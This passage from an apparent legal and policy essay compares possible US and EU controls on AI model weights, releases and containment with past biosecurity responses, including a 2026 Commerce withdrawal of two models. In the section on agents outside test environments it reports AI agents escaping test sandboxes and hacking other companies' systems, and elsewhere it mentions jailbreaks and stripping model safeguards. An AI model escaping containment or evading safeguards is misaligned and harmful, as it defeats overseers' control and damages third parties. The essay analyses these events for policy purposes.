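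But a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory won't show that anything is missing. A pathogen can multiply too, but growing it takes equipment, skill and time, whereas a copy of the weights is ready to use. Inspectors can also find and destroy stolen vials, but nobody can recall every copy of weights that are on the internet.

Running the largest models still takes a lot of chips, which gives officials a second chance to limit the harm from a leak. That won't help with a small model like the start-up's, which might run on an ordinary office computer.

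Weights matter more than the rest of a model because the other parts are easier to reproduce. Much of the design and supporting code is already public, or others can work it out. Someone with the weights can also more easily remove safety measures, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the first export control on weights. It required a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if the developer had used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Officials would normally refuse a licence, except for 18 allied and partner countries. Companies based in those countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

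The control did not apply to published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send its model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly online. Export law is similar for microbiologists, since publishing a method can free it from controls that would apply to sharing it privately with a colleague abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the exemption on practical grounds. It knew of no open model trained above the threshold, and thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights also let small companies build products and independent researchers study risks and defences. The bureau concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the dangers, but it promised to keep watching and to consider action if the risks grew. It evidently thought that controlling open weights later was possible.

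The bureau applied the same logic to closed models. It exempted any less capable than the best open model, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. Each more powerful open release would therefore have left fewer closed models under control.

The threshold created another gap. The bureau gave the example of a model trained on biological data that could help non-experts make weapons, but such a specialized model could need far fewer than 10^26 operations. The start-up could then legally have sent the model's weights to almost any customer abroad, whatever the model had learned about viruses. The bureau acknowledged that the amount of computing was only a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures.

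Companies never had to comply with the control on weights. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 the rule on remote access to chips formally removed the control. The government can still write another. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the general export regulations remained in place, and the Commerce Department used export controls again in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

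### Whether weights are speech

If officials tried to stop a developer from publishing its weights, the developer would argue that the weights were as much a part of its scientific work as the paper. When the government asked for comments on open models in 2024, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla similarly warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue, and cited the encryption cases. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

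Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads weights. A typical model has billions of them, and even an expert could not tell what the model does without running it or analysing it with a computer. People mainly share weights so that a machine can use them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and classifies sharing weights as conduct.

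Supporters of protection could reply that an expert can still learn a great deal about the model from its weights. Rozenshtein answers with law professor Orin Kerr's point that everything conveys information about itself. The best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart, but that doesn't make selling padlocks a form of speech.

A better reply compares weights with scientific data. Earthquake sensor readings are just as hard to interpret by eye, yet few people would let the government require a license to publish them. Other researchers may need the weights to check a developer's claims, much as biologists need a full description of a method to repeat an experiment. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but responds that most people use weights to run a model, not to study a record of something else.

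Users may have rights too. The government can't ban a video game just because no one can read the file that contains it, and the same might be true of a model that people use to write or learn. This depends on whether what a model produces counts as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it does, and criticizes a judge who doubted it. But most people use AI models over the internet without needing the weights, so even a strong right to use a model may not include a right to a copy of its weights.

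Rozenshtein is probably right about most releases, but the 2026 gun ruling leaves developers a possible argument. The court denied First Amendment protection only to code with no actual or intended expressive use. A developer that published its weights with a paper, and invited researchers to examine them, could describe an expressive use in its complaint. If a court accepted this, it would then decide how important the government's interest was and whether the restriction went further than necessary. Corley lost on those questions, and a developer could too.

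The free speech argument for publishing weights might also be stronger for biological dangers than for cyber ones. A model that breaks into computers can do harm without anyone learning anything from it, so a rule against releasing it would be aimed at what it does. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen does harm only if a person reads the explanation and acts on it, so its developer could argue that the government was trying to keep knowledge from readers, as if it were banning a paper.

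No appeals court has yet decided whether model weights are speech. A general requirement to get a licence before publishing weights would be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the same requirement for papers, but more vulnerable than a rule requiring developers to keep weights secure.

### Giving access without giving a copy

An open release usually combines several components, such as a paper, source code, training data and weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the law should consider these separately instead of treating openness as all or nothing. A rule could then restrict the weights of a dangerous model but not the paper or source code. Such a rule would also be easier to defend as the less restrictive option.

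The plan to redact the bird flu papers failed mainly because officials had no way to give the methods only to those who needed them. An AI developer can restrict access in this way by keeping the weights and letting selected people use the model over the internet. The developer can also cut off anyone who later misuses the model, which officials couldn't do with a scientist who had already read the methods.

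Companies already do this. Anthropic offers the general public a version of its leading model with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and lets organizations in those fields apply for another version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 2025 export rule placed no new restrictions on foreign customers who used a model this way. A government that wanted to restrict weights would therefore avoid the practical problem it could not solve over bird flu, although the restriction would still hamper researchers who need to examine the weights.

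### Biology done on a computer

Current federal policy barely affects the start-up's work. The July 2026 biology policy generally exempts work done entirely on a computer and leaves an interagency group to monitor it.

AI developers have supported a control at the next step, when somebody turns a design into physical material. According to Nextgov, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other technology leaders and scientists signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make DNA companies screen their online orders and keep records of them. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, and that AI might erode that barrier.

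## Which binding controls an AI shock could produce

After biological shocks, agencies mostly used powers they already had. When Congress acted, it extended control over pathogens and the people who held them. If AI follows this pattern, officials will respond to the next shock by using an existing power in a new way. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models.

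### The withdrawal of two models

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The president probably could not have created such a requirement alone. The order cites no statute, and courts would have quickly blocked a permit system without a statutory basis, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

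Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Tech Policy Press reported that Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 to break into computers. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

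Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Officials had often used these letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The letter became public on June 16. Commerce had relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It had also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this was an odd choice for a ban on people from every country.

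More seriously, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. The user sends a question, receives an answer and never sees the weights. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but Commerce has said that potential access is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, work out the source code from it.

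Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible for the weights themselves but doubtful for remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members did not think the law already covered it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also invoked the exemption for informational materials that had helped publishers against the Treasury in 2004. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored the models the next day, and Legion dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane,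 the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on the legal basis for the controls, and Commerce could still send a similar letter.

While the ban was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and released the model widely in July after government testing. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, because a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a request.

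HHS also made a request of the journals over the bird flu papers, but it had nothing to threaten them with. In AI, the government does have a threat, though its legality is doubtful.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and have kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to see it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release anything about it.

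### Stolen weights

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model, the closest biological precedent would be the 2002 law on laboratory security and staff checks, which followed the anthrax letters. Judging by that law, developers would probably have to meet security standards and vet everyone who can copy the weights.

The Commerce Department could act first, using as a draft the control on closed weights that it issued in January 2025 but never enforced. But export law mainly concerns foreigners. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights would immediately apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include some of the researchers best able to fix a security problem. A duty to protect weights from theft by Americans as well would probably require a statute like the one Congress passed in 2002.

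Developers would have a weak free speech case against such a rule, since it would not stop them from publishing anything. They could argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, unless Congress authorized the rule. The rule would do nothing about the copy already stolen. It might also miss an insider with a clean record, as background checks would have missed Bruce Ivins.

### An agent outside its test environment

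A mild version of this shock has already occurred. In July 2026 an AI agent escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ComplexDiscovery reported. The hack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to Lawfare. Anthropic has also disclosed that some of its own agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

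The biological counterpart is the laboratory accidents of 2014, which led to a funding pause and tighter oversight. The government has little control over OpenAI or Anthropic through funding. Federal prosecutors could use the main computer crime statute, which the June order directs the attorney general to enforce against people who use AI for hacking. That law generally requires intent, so it applies more readily to an attacker than to a developer whose test went wrong. Unless Congress writes containment rules, the most likely binding duties in the United States are therefore those in state laws, such as incident reporting.

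European officials have more direct power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. As of December 4, it was planning to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month, according to Reuters, which cited Bloomberg.

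Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so it may not cover a model that escapes during a test. If the Commission reasons as the first Dutch court did in the bird flu case, it will read the exemption narrowly. An investigation might still find no violation, and the companies could challenge any penalty in court.

Containment rules would reduce the risk from companies that follow them. They would not help much with a small developer that no regulator is watching, or with an agent that behaves well in testing and causes damage after release.

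### A published method

If investigators traced an attack to a paper, perhaps one on how to strip the safeguards from a model, the biological record suggests that Congress would hold hearings but pass no law restricting publication. Conferences and journals would promise to screen submissions, and agencies would add terms to university grants. A law restricting publication would face the presumption against prior restraint, and a grant term that let officials block a paper would face the objections that Stanford raised in 1991.

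These measures would leave nearly all the danger in place, because the paper would still be online and grant terms don't bind companies. Companies may hold back some methods anyway to keep them from competitors, so less of the most advanced work may be published than in biology.

| Shock | Control the record predicts | Authority | Likely legal challenge | Danger left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Security standards and staff checks | Export law for foreign access; a new statute for the rest | Commerce exceeded its powers | The stolen copy; insiders |
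| Attack with a downloadable model | Duties on companies that host or run models, and on sellers of physical inputs | Export law for foreign customers; a new statute for the rest | Weak against these duties; strong against a licence to publish weights | Most of it, since copies remain |
| Agent escapes from a test | Containment rules and incident reports | EU AI Act; state laws; perhaps a new federal statute | Research is exempt (Europe); compelled speech (state laws) | Small developers; failures after release |
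| Published method | Voluntary screening and grant terms | Agencies' power over grants | Unconstitutional conditions | Nearly all of it |

### An attack with a downloadable model

Binding controls are hardest to forecast for a model that anyone can download, because its weights share features with both a pathogen sample and a published paper. Suppose criminals download such a model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down hospital computers in several states. Patients die, and investigators identify the model.

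Officials could not recall an open-weight model after its release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*. Any new control would therefore have to apply to the next model, or to the companies and equipment that people need to run the released one.

The most obvious response would be to require a licence before anyone posts the weights of a powerful model. No current law clearly provides for this. Export rules exempt published software, and the January 2025 control expressly left out published weights. Commerce might still send an "is informed" letter to an American developer about to post a new model, on the theory that the weights were not yet public and that posting them would send them abroad. Such a letter would have a firmer basis than the June letter in one respect, because the weights themselves would leave the company's computers.

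The developer would reply that the exemption exists to protect publication, and that a model becomes exempt as soon as it is posted. It could add that Congress never clearly gave Commerce control over an entire industry's releases. The Supreme Court requires clear authorization for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

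Congress could authorize licensing of model weights, but the law could still be challenged under the First Amendment. Because courts have not decided whether weights are speech, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start. These would presumably include a clear standard and the prompt court review that the film licensing cases required. A statute that included these protections and covered only the most dangerous models would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a licensing requirement for biology papers.

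Industry would fight restrictions on open models. On July 24, 2026, more than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging Washington not to impose them, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side—and the Implications Are Enormous* (2026). Lawfare reported that the signatories later grew to more than 230 companies and organizations. Less than two weeks after the letter was published, it emerged that the government's framework did not cover open models. Biologists had far less money behind them when they defended open publication.

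That timing doesn't prove the letter worked. The framework depended on developers' cooperation, and Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. A licensing law would have the same weakness, because many of the best open models are Chinese and their developers don't need US permission to release them. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would mainly send their users to Chinese ones.

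Officials have considered acting against the Chinese models directly. In July the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Other proposals would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. These ideas responded to alleged copying, but an attack would give their supporters a stronger argument. Sanctions could stop American companies from dealing with Moonshot, but they might not be able to ban downloads of its free model weights, because sanctions law exempts informational materials and no court has decided whether weights qualify.

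The companies that run models for other people are easier to regulate. A large model needs many chips, which most attackers would have to rent. Congress could require data centres to identify their customers, keep records and cut off anyone who uses a model for an attack. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to prevent misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if officials apply them at the right points.

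A rule on data centres would raise few free speech problems because it would regulate a commercial service. If the attack were biological, Congress would probably regulate the companies that sell DNA, as AI developers have already asked it to do.

Regulators could also take a middle course between licensing a release and ignoring it. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues for requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Regulators could enforce this duty with fines after a release, which would avoid the presumption against prior restraint. The duty would still be hard to enforce against foreign or anonymous developers.

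Binding rules for data centres and other suppliers are therefore the most likely outcome, along with restrictions on using Chinese models in government systems. A general licensing requirement for publishing weights is less likely, but not remote. It would be much more likely if the attackers had used an American model and its developer was about to release a stronger one, because officials could then target a specific company and would have to act before the release.

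Rules on data centres would leave a lot of danger because they could not stop someone from running a small model on an office computer or renting chips in a country that did not cooperate. According to Lawfare, the UK's AI Security Institute found in the summer of 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the strongest closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available to download within a year. Hospitals and software companies could use the months before then to repair their systems. The June order provides for this by creating a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

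### Objections to reasoning from biology

Biology may be the wrong precedent because its knowledge was spread among thousands of laboratories, while a few companies hold the strongest AI models. In this respect AI resembles nuclear physics in 1946, when Congress did impose secrecy. Officials can also pressure a handful of companies without a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House intervention over Mythos that relied only on the risk that Anthropic's relations with the government would worsen, not on any specific authority.

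This objection is largely right about closed models, and it is a good reason to expect more control over their release than biologists faced over their papers. It is a weaker argument for general secrecy. The American nuclear monopoly lasted years, while AI developers' lead over downloadable models lasts months. Many of the methods are also already published, and private companies in several countries use them.

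Another objection is that the government can restrict a model's release without restricting any paper. This is true, and it fits the biological pattern, in which officials controlled dangerous materials but not descriptions of them. The objection works for Fable 5 because it distinguishes release from publication. But when a company posts a model's weights, the release is itself a publication, so that distinction does not settle the case of an open model.

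Export control has already worked, at least in the sense that Anthropic obeyed. Of all the episodes since 1995, this one is the closest to the Dutch licence for the bird flu paper, and it supports the view that officials use whatever power is available. But it is weak evidence for a lasting system, because the controls ended in less than three weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized them as an arbitrary use of a law meant for something else. The administration's allies were also divided. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the action against Anthropic but, after the request to OpenAI, warned against abandoning the president's pro-innovation strategy.

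The hardest objection to answer is that a large enough shock could change the law. Judges defer more to the government in an emergency, and Judge Warren's reasoning in the hydrogen bomb case would favour the government whenever the possible harm was catastrophic. Congress could also quickly pass legislation it had refused to pass for years.

The number of deaths in past biological shocks has been a poor guide to how strict the response would be. The anthrax letters killed five people and led to criminal laws on possessing pathogens, while Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans and led, five years later, to a rule on grants. Neither shock led to control of publication, which gives some reason to doubt that an AI shock would. But no biological shock has combined mass deaths with clear proof that a publication caused them, so a shock that did could still lead to a different response.

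The politics of AI also make new law more likely. Biologists and their journals almost unanimously opposed government control of publication, while AI companies are split. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models closed, so such a law would burden them less than it would burden a company that gives its weights away, and it might hold back their competitors.

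Some of this support may be defensive. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that AI companies were cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps", much as journal editors may have done in 2003. Whatever the motive, Congress could pass a law on blocking closed models without overcoming opposition from the whole industry. Members have already introduced two bills on these issues, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary and subject to court review.

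### Forecasts

Each forecast covers the two years after the kind of shock it concerns. The period for escaped agents began in July 2026. The forecast about published methods is the most certain, and the one about downloadable models is the least.

| Shock | Forecast | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Congress or Commerce makes security standards for closed weights compulsory | Standards are still voluntary after two years |
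| Attack with a downloadable model | New binding rules apply to data centres, hosts or sellers of physical inputs, and developers can still post weights without a licence | A general licensing rule for posting weights takes effect and stays in force for a year, or no binding rule follows |
| Agent escapes from a test | The European Commission orders at least one developer to change its practices, or fines it, before any US federal agency does | A US agency acts first, or neither acts by July 2028 |
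| Published method | Congress does not require approval before scientists publish unclassified AI research | Congress passes such a law and it stays in force for a year |
| New alarm about a closed American model | Commerce or the White House restricts the model before Congress passes a law on blocking releases | Congress acts first, or officials leave the model available |
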